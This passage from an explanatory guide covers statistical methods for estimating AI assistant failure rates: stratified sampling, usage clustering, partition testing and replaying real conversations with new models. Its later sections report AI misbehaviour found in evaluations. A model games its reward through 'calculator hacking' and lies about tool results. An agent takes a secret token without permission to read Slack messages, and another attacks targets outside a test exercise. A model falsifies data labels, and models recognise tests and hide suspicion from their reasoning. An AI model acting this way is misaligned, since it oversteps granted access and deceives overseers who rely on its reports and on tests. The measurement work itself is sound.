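Neyman allocation gives a 95% margin of 0.97 percentage points around the 5.8%. Proportional allocation gives 0.99, and a plain random sample of 2,000 conversations from the same four uses gives 1.00. The margins are so close because the four standard deviations differ by less than a factor of two. With the Neyman margin and the leftover stratum included, the overall rate is between 4.8% and 11.8%. The 200 labels on leftover conversations would narrow this range far more than any reallocation of the 2,000.

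Stratifying still lets the maker control how many labels each use receives, which a plain random sample does not. The 322 labels on advice put its failure rate between about 4% and 9%, and a maker who needs a more precise estimate for advice can add more labels there.

Neyman's formula also requires the failure rates that the maker is trying to measure. The usual solution is to grade a small pilot sample and put its rates into the formula. However, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make the result less efficient than splitting the labels equally. For example, a pilot of 50 summaries has a 28% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the formula would assign no further labels to summaries, and the maker would record their failure rate as zero.

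The opposite mistake is to use too many labels on a stratum that looked erratic in the pilot by chance. *TS-Neyman* (2026) tries to avoid both mistakes by choosing one label at a time. Each time, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum given the data so far, then samples from the stratum where one more label would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still has a chance of being chosen.

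### Oversampling and weighting back

A developer may want to grade more of the conversations where it expects failures. This doesn't bias the estimated failure rate as long as the developer weights each result by the number of conversations it represents.

Suppose an automatic grader flags 5% of the 1.5 million advice conversations. People would find failures in half of the flagged ones and in 3.7% of the rest, which gives the overall rate of 6%. The maker wants to catch as many failures as possible, so it uses 300 of its 322 advice labels on flagged conversations and 22 on the others. Each label on a flagged conversation then represents 250 conversations, and each of the other labels represents about 65,000.

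The weighted estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample, because a single failure among the 22 unflagged conversations raises the estimated rate for advice by 4.3 points. Its standard error is 3.8 points, against 1.3 for 322 advice conversations drawn at random. Neyman's formula would assign 39 labels to flagged conversations and 283 to the rest, for a standard error of 1.1 points, which is as precise as about 436 random labels. Oversampling flagged conversations moderately therefore improves the estimate, but heavy oversampling is worse than random sampling unless the maker only wants examples of failures.

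Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* when they first adapted an existing method to language models. The method picks questions according to how uncertain a smaller surrogate model is about them, then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. It did not beat uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the larger model, the question had a small chance of selection and a huge weight if selected.

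The paper's own method uses the surrogate's uncertainty to form strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest are split into four more by degree of disagreement. An approximate Neyman rule then divides the labels among the strata. Averaged over the experiments, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by 22.9%, so about 1,540 labels would give the same precision as 2,000.

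The rule is more cautious than its name suggests because it adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which cannot exceed 0.5 for right-or-wrong answers. It therefore samples one stratum at most 1.67 times as heavily as another (1.25/0.75). Liu, Liu and colleagues also measured the savings on benchmarks with known answers, such as graduate-level science questions, because they regard grading open-ended output as an unsolved problem. The savings might be smaller for advice, particularly if the surrogate's answers vary for reasons unrelated to quality.

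In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately compared sampling plans using human judgments. They used three sets of human preferences between responses, and human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They hid the human labels, revealed a quarter of them according to each plan, and compared the estimate with the result from all the labels. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the full result.

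Most of the benefit came from sorting responses into ten bins by an AI judge's score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size. On the preference data, sampling without these bins raised the error by 7% to 62%. Correcting the binned estimate with the scores, as prediction-powered inference does, could lower the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible fixed coefficients.

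Across the 19 systems, allocating labels unequally based on the judge's confidence changed the error by anywhere from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. The worst result came from a system whose highest-scoring bin had near-certain scores from the judge, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5. People had found the evidence adequate for only 77% of the answers in that bin. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend proportional sampling within score bins as a starting point.

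Using too many bins can increase the error. With 100 labels, one of the preference sets had 40 strata, 30 of them with two labels each, and halving the number of bins reduced the error. *Stratified Samples* (2012), a set of lecture notes, cites experiments by the statistician William Cochran in which two to six strata did better than a plain random sample and adding more brought diminishing returns.

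### Building strata from usage data

The assistant's maker based the five categories on its own idea of how people use the assistant. Conversation logs give a better list, but reading millions of private conversations is neither practical nor acceptable. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic automates the work. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software converts the descriptions into numerical representations and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering method. A model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

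On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which move between topics. Sorting errors do not bias the overall estimate if the maker uses the same sorting to calculate the shares and to draw the samples. If Clio puts some code requests under advice, the "advice" failure rate will cover a mixture of the two, but the weighted total will still be right because those requests count toward advice in both places. Sorting errors can bias the total if the shares come from Clio but the failure rates come from a separate test that someone has labelled "advice".

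The grouping should depend only on users' input, which is why *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, clustered conversations by the users' messages alone. If replies also influenced the groups, a new model that refused more often could change the size of every stratum even if users asked for the same things.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, so a rare but dangerous use may never appear in its list. *Urania* (2025) adds a mathematical privacy guarantee to a similar process, with about 4,000 narrow summaries under some 70 broad headings. A maker using such a system should sample the discarded conversations as a separate stratum instead of rescaling the remaining shares to 100%.

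Usage data often exclude some conversations from the start, as these examples show:

- *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with Claude after Anthropic had removed those that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total.
- Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, left out business and programming traffic and every conversation with a file attachment.
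- OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public record of what people use ChatGPT for, omits enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

For the assistant, leaving out attachments would remove most of the summaries. Leaving out 5% of conversations for any reason would add as much as 5 percentage points to the upper bound, as the unclassified conversations do.

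Makers without their own logs can use public collections of conversations, but the mix of uses varies between them. Tamkin and colleagues found that code made up 15% to 25% of conversations in each dataset they examined, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more people testing the model's limits.

Surveys can also reach people who use a product in ways that don't show up in the logs, but they count people, while the profile is made up of shares of conversations. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage data, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, made up 1.9% of conversations in OpenAI's logs, while other research had named therapy as one of the main uses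 of chatbots. These findings could both be true if many people ask about work every day and have a personal conversation only occasionally.

### Wrong or changing shares

If the shares are wrong, the estimate is off by the sum of each share's error times that stratum's failure rate. If 10 percentage points of the assistant's use moved from code to factual questions, the measured contribution would rise to 6.2%. The increase of 0.10 × (9% − 5%), or 0.4 points, is smaller than the sampling margin. Shifts between uses with similar failure rates have little effect on the estimate.

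Growth in the unmeasured part matters much more. If 5 percentage points of use moved from summaries to "anything else", the range would widen from 5.8–10.8% to 5.7–15.7%. A new feature can easily cause such a shift, because its first users will do things that no existing category describes.

Published figures show that shares do move this fast. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays and an influx of casual users explain part of this. For its next report, from June, Anthropic sampled continuously instead of for a single week and found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A maker who sampled only on weekdays would therefore consistently underestimate the share of personal use.

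The mix of questions within a stratum can also change while the stratum's share stays the same. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax topics were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. Suppose tax questions are normally 0.5% of the assistant's conversations and the assistant gets 30% of them wrong. Tax questions would then produce about 500 failures on an ordinary day and 4,000 on April 14. If the extra tax questions displaced other factual questions, the stratum's share in the profile would still be 35%, but a failure rate measured on factual questions in May would be too low for April 14.

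Recent data reduce these errors, but a longer period covers more seasons. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long window and later suspected that the latest conversations would have been better. The maker can get both benefits by sampling conversations from a full year and updating each stratum's share of use every month. This works as long as the failure rate within each stratum stays steady, so the maker should also grade a few new conversations from each one.

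### A small group with a very high failure rate

An average failure rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose 0.5% of advice conversations, or 7,500 a month, ask about drug doses, and the assistant gives a wrong dose in 80% of them. These 6,000 failures add only 0.4 percentage points to the 6% failure rate for advice. A sample of 322 advice conversations would include one or two about drug doses on average, and would have a 20% chance of including none.

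Neyman allocation would give a separate stratum of dose questions only about three of the 2,000 labels, because it minimizes the variance of the estimated overall failure rate, which dose questions hardly affect. They are still worth oversampling because a wrong dose can do far more harm than a clumsy paragraph.

If the maker grades 100 dose questions and finds 80 failures, and grades 322 other advice conversations and finds 18, the pooled failure rate is 98 out of 422, or 23%. Weighting each group by its share of real advice conversations gives 0.005 × 80% + 0.995 × 5.6%, which is again 6.0%. The maker can then publish both the 6% rate for advice and the 80% rate for doses, but someone has to suspect that dose questions are a problem before sampling them separately.

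### Does dividing the inputs help to find failures?

Software engineers argued over this for years. *Partition testing* divides a program's possible inputs into classes and runs tests from each, while *random testing* draws inputs from the whole. Their usual measure of success was the chance that *n* tests reveal at least one failure. If the program fails on a share *θ* of inputs, and on a share *θ*ᵢ of those in class *i*, where the tester runs *n*ᵢ tests, that chance is

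1 − (1 − *θ*)ⁿ for random testing and 1 − Π(1 − *θ*ᵢ)<sup>*n*ᵢ</sup> for partition testing,

where Π means the product over all classes.

Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated random testing and partition testing and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective, although most testers had assumed that a systematic method would easily win. The simulations used 25 or 50 classes of inputs, with one partition test in each. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5%. Under those conditions, partition testing was only slightly better, and 32 random tests matched 25 partitioned ones.

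Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that the simulation's conditions explained the earlier result, since the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should. They varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing gained more when random inputs seldom reached the failing classes. They concluded that its advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures are likely. Having many classes whose members behave alike is much less useful.

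In their simplest model, all classes are equally common and all the failures are in one of them. Partition testing then has a clear advantage only if the number of classes is of the same order as 1/*θ*, where *θ* is the failure rate. Wrong doses occur in 0.06% of the assistant's conversations, so a maker who didn't suspect doses when dividing up use would need roughly 1,700 classes.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used proofs instead of simulation. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), Weyuker and Jeng showed that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. The two methods perform equally well when the failing inputs are spread evenly across the classes. If the classes differ in size or in number of tests, partition testing can be many times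 worse, because the failures may lie in a large class that gets few tests.

Later work extended the guarantee to classes of different sizes. Proportional allocation is the only rule that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The proof covers classes that do not overlap and tests drawn at random within each class. In practice, the number of tests in each class must be rounded to a whole number, so the guarantee is only approximate. Chen, Tse and Yu also stress that proportional allocation is not necessarily the best rule. A tester who knows something about where the failures are can do better with another allocation. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, also defended partition testing and argued that some earlier conclusions against it were incorrect.

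The chance of finding a wrong dose depends heavily on how the sample is allocated. A random sample of 2,000 conversations has a 70% chance of containing at least one, and so does a proportional sample with 300 advice conversations. If the maker considered advice unimportant and graded only 50 advice conversations, the chance would drop to 18%. If dose questions had their own stratum, grading two conversations from it would give a 96% chance.

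## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Grading live conversations only works for a version of the assistant that people already use. To estimate a new version's failure rates before release, its maker can take real conversations with the current version, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new version write the reply. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 models and compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

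### How the method works

The part of the conversation before the cut is the *prefix*. It includes the old model's earlier replies. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
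4. Add these to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion that users make it, so the results don't need the weights used in the summary test, and nobody has to sort requests into categories. These proportions should hold for the new model as long as people use it much as they used the old one.

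Each forecast covers one reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the replay doesn't show whether the new model would have taken the conversation in a different direction. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement, so their rates are per reply. A developer who wants a rate per conversation has to convert them.

### The forecasts and their rivals

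Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, including harassment, help with crimes, and replies that reinforce delusions or encourage emotional dependence. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's result, claiming to have finished work it has not done, or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. One of the nine, a statement in the model's reasoning that it is being tested, is not misbehavior in itself.

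GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For the conduct categories, it also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so some categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Fabricated facts" covers only replies in which the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. The rate for GPT-5.2 was about 0.3% of replies, far below the 5.8% of responses in which OpenAI found a major factual error, because most errors don't involve the model contradicting its own reasoning.

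The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, including some 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so they could not have influenced the forecasts.

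Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumes that every failure rate stays the same as the previous model's. The second uses difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine categories of disallowed content, the researchers plotted three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts against their rates in real use, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use. The assistant's maker used much the same method for summaries and factual questions, but with six data points instead of three.

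### Multiplicative error

Missing by 5 failures per 100,000 replies is much more serious when the true rate is 10 than when it is 100. *Multiplicative error* captures this by taking whichever of two ratios is larger:

multiplicative error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1x, and a forecast of double or half the true rate has an error of 2x. The measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, though a developer deciding whether to release a model will usually be more concerned about underestimates.

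The ratio breaks down when either count is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore applied *Jeffreys smoothing*, which turns *K* failures in *N* replies into a rate of

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

If a simulation of 200,000 replies contains no failures, the smoothed forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. If 14 failures then turn up in 700,000 real replies, the smoothed rate is 2.07 per 100,000 and the error is 8.3x. Smoothing makes almost no difference for common behaviors, but for rare ones much of the error can depend on the smoothing convention. Adding 1 to the failures and 2 to the replies, another standard choice, would reduce the error in this example to 4.3x.

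### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5x from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of such changes.

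The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts in predicting large changes is smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content. No model produced any in response to these prompts, so they predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Also, nobody can identify the large changes before release, because that requires knowing the real rates. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

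Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. This is less impressive because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that identifies the common ones will score well. A forecast that assumes no change in the rates is a harder baseline to beat. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

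| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best in the first row, where the rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. For concealed uncertainty, the simulation predicted an increase, but the rate barely changed. Across all 20 categories, the median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5x, both for the simulation and for assuming that nothing would change.

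The registered test used a different score, the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how improbable a forecast *p* makes the observed count:

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*.

The simulation scored better (lower) than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate. A few common behaviors largely determine this average. The simulation's loss to the no-change forecast on fabricated facts was larger than its overall deficit, while its gain on lying about tools was nearly as large. The team had also miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts into its registration as 74 instead of 267.7. This error favored the simulation, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

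The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory because they again found a mistake, this time in the forecast from the difficult prompts, and fixed it after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5x, but in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that a replay is useful to the assistant's maker mainly as a warning of large changes. When the replay shows a small difference, the current version's rate is probably the better forecast.

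### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning that a model has learned to satisfy its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of that model and detected the behavior, so the method would have caught it in time. No other new kind of misalignment appeared in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so this is the only test of whether the audit can find new kinds.

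For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate rose to 35.2, so the forecast was 21x too low. At the invented assistant's scale, with one reply per conversation, the maker would have expected 170 cases a month and seen 3,520.

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after the release, with GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from its own conversations. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replays its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

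*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, so it is the input gap from the comparison of test and real documents, expressed as a ratio. Only the environment differs in the second bracket, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so it is the behavior gap. If new kinds of conversation make a forecast 1.5x too low and the environment makes it 1.5x too high, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct only by luck.

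The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since replaced it. This is better news than the opposite result, because developers can fix their own software but can't know in advance what users will ask.

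For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with real use. Even after the repair, the median error was 1.5x, and sampling noise could not explain several of the differences. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-5.6's simulated results with GPT-5.5's simulated results instead of its results from real use, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both models.

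A developer can use the same idea to forecast a rate:

forecast = old model's rate in use × (new model's rate in replay / old model's rate in replay).

GPT-5.2 produced harassment 56.0 times per 100,000 replies in use but only 37.6 times in replay. GPT-5.4 produced it 36.5 times in replay, which is the direct forecast of its rate in use. The adjusted forecast multiplies GPT-5.2's rate in use by the ratio of the two replay rates, which gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4. The real rate was 63.4. Over the nine categories of disallowed content for which Williams and colleagues published all the necessary rates, the adjustment lowers the median error from about 1.5x to about 1.25x, although it makes four of the nine forecasts worse. The adjustment helps only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by a similar factor.

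The assistant's maker can apply this to wrong drug doses, which occur in 60 of every 100,000 live conversations with the current version. Suppose the maker replays 200,000 conversations with both the current and new versions, generating one reply per conversation from each. The current version gives 90 wrong doses and the new one gives 60. The direct forecast for the new version is therefore 30 per 100,000, or 3,000 a month. But the current version's replay rate was only 45 per 100,000, compared with its live rate of 60, so the adjusted forecast is 60 × 30/45 = 40 per 100,000, or 4,000 a month. Accounting only for chance variation in the two replay counts, the 95% interval is about 2,900 to 5,500 a month.

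### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside the company can't sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's makers collected these in 2023 and 2024 by giving free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply, and the team compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

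The mean error was 2.44x with WildChat, against 1.75x with recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, but a developer choosing between two versions would want stronger evidence. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for the conduct categories from 2.5x to 3.1x, but the difference was not statistically significant.

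Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though they were written more than a year before the behavior appeared. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new failure if ordinary requests trigger it.

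The predictions were much worse for six categories tied to agentic work, where Sheahan and Carroll report raw multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That can't describe a typical forecast on the scale used above, because the mean error they give for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, is 3.6x. A few predictions at or close to zero probably account for most of the difference. Still, errors in the six were also significantly larger on a separate score designed for rare events. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles a long task with tools.

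WildChat also allows comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. Those eleven ranked almost identically on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

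This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as overcompliance and weak handling of uncertainty may largely determine the Petri scores too. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious failures.

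### Simulating tools for agents

A chat reply can be replayed from its text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, databases and web services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets during the test. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model as a *tool simulator*. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a response that the real tool would plausibly have returned.

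One test replayed about 120,000 internal sessions of the coding agent Codex, in which GPT-5.4 had worked for OpenAI's employees. GPT-5.5 was the new model, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. The simulator had access to the original session, so it could repeat real responses and failures; a copy of the code from that time, where it could run commands; a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results; and read-only network services.

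To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A careless judge would also score close to 50%, but the 11.6% result shows that this one could recognize a poor imitation.

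The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and later results were a little lower. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions won 42% of the comparisons for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The original session is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. New kinds of failure may well begin this way, so the simulation could be least realistic in some of the cases that matter most.

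### Use in later system cards

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, regenerating the last reply in recent GPT-5.4 conversations. By the time of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted that misrepresentation of completed work would fall by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10%. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests. If there were no real changes in 20 categories, about two would still appear significant by chance, so the smaller predictions deserve little confidence.

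The forecast for internal coding work was that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more *severity 3* actions, which OpenAI defines as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. This is one of the few later checks against real use, but it is imperfect because some of the prefixes came from sessions with an earlier version of the same model.

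OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) at severity 3 or above and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 30% to 69%, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common.

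In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks differ.

### Recognizing a test

A replay may also give the wrong rate because the model notices that it is in one. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

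| | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate detector classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and staged temptations to misbehave. The detector was another copy of GPT-5.2, which read each finished conversation and judged whether it was real. Its reasoning showed that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

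Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. The detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, and on all three measures the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

These measures do not show that the model behaved differently. The detector answered a direct question, but a model doing a task may never assess whether the task is real. It may also recognize a test and behave the same way. A mathematics problem is obviously a test, but recognizing this does not give the model the answer. The second and third measures come closer to showing a change in behavior because they count what the model wrote while working, but a model may mention a test without acting differently.

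Suppose a model would fail on a share *r* of the test inputs if it took them for real, and that recognizing the test prevents a share *a* of those failures. The measured rate is then

*r* × (1 − *a*).

The assistant's overall rate of 5.8% would be measured as 5.2% if *a* were 10%, and as about 0.6% if it were 90%. Here *a* is the share of failures prevented because the model recognizes a test, which can be far higher or lower than the share of tests it recognizes. If the model is suspicious mainly when someone tempts it to do something wrong, recognizing even a small share of tests could hide most of its failures.

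The Astra simulation shows how hard this is to rule out. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain Astra's lower rate.

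Astra was aware in about 5,200 tasks and had 39 fewer flags than Sol. Awareness would account for the entire difference if it had prevented a severe action in 39 of those tasks, or 0.75%. That share is more than five times Sol's overall rate of severe actions, so awareness would have to be concentrated in the riskiest tasks. Removing the aware cases makes this explanation unlikely, as long as the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention suspicion is weaker evidence that the model had none than it was for earlier models.

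Recognizing a test can also raise a model's measured failure rate, because the model may behave carelessly when it believes that nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the results overstate the danger in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies acted out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. The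 institute has not yet established how much this belief affects Astra's behavior.

In one simulated research task, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra would otherwise have failed as often as Sol, recognizing the test would have had to prevent more than 99% of its failures to explain the whole difference. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, given this level of awareness and only a few days of testing.

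METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less in tests, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't settle this question, since doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

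Most of this evidence comes from reading what models write, and OpenAI acknowledges that its judgments about whether such reasoning changed a model's behavior are not causal. The assistant's maker could run an experiment on its own system by replaying the same 20,000 prefixes twice, once unchanged and once with an added line stating that the conversation is a test, and grading both sets the same way. With a failure rate near 5.8%, a difference of about half a percentage point would be distinguishable from chance. This difference would measure the effect of telling the model that it is being tested. If the model already recognizes signs of a test in the unchanged replay, they will affect both sets of replies, and the comparison will understate the effect.

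## What a test with few or no failures can show

Some failures are too rare to count in a replay of ordinary size. Suppose people read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from the replay and find no severe failures, such as the assistant telling someone with heart attack symptoms that they don't need help. The measured rate is zero, but the assistant handles 10 million conversations a month, so the true rate could still be high enough to produce thousands of severe failures a month.

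### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

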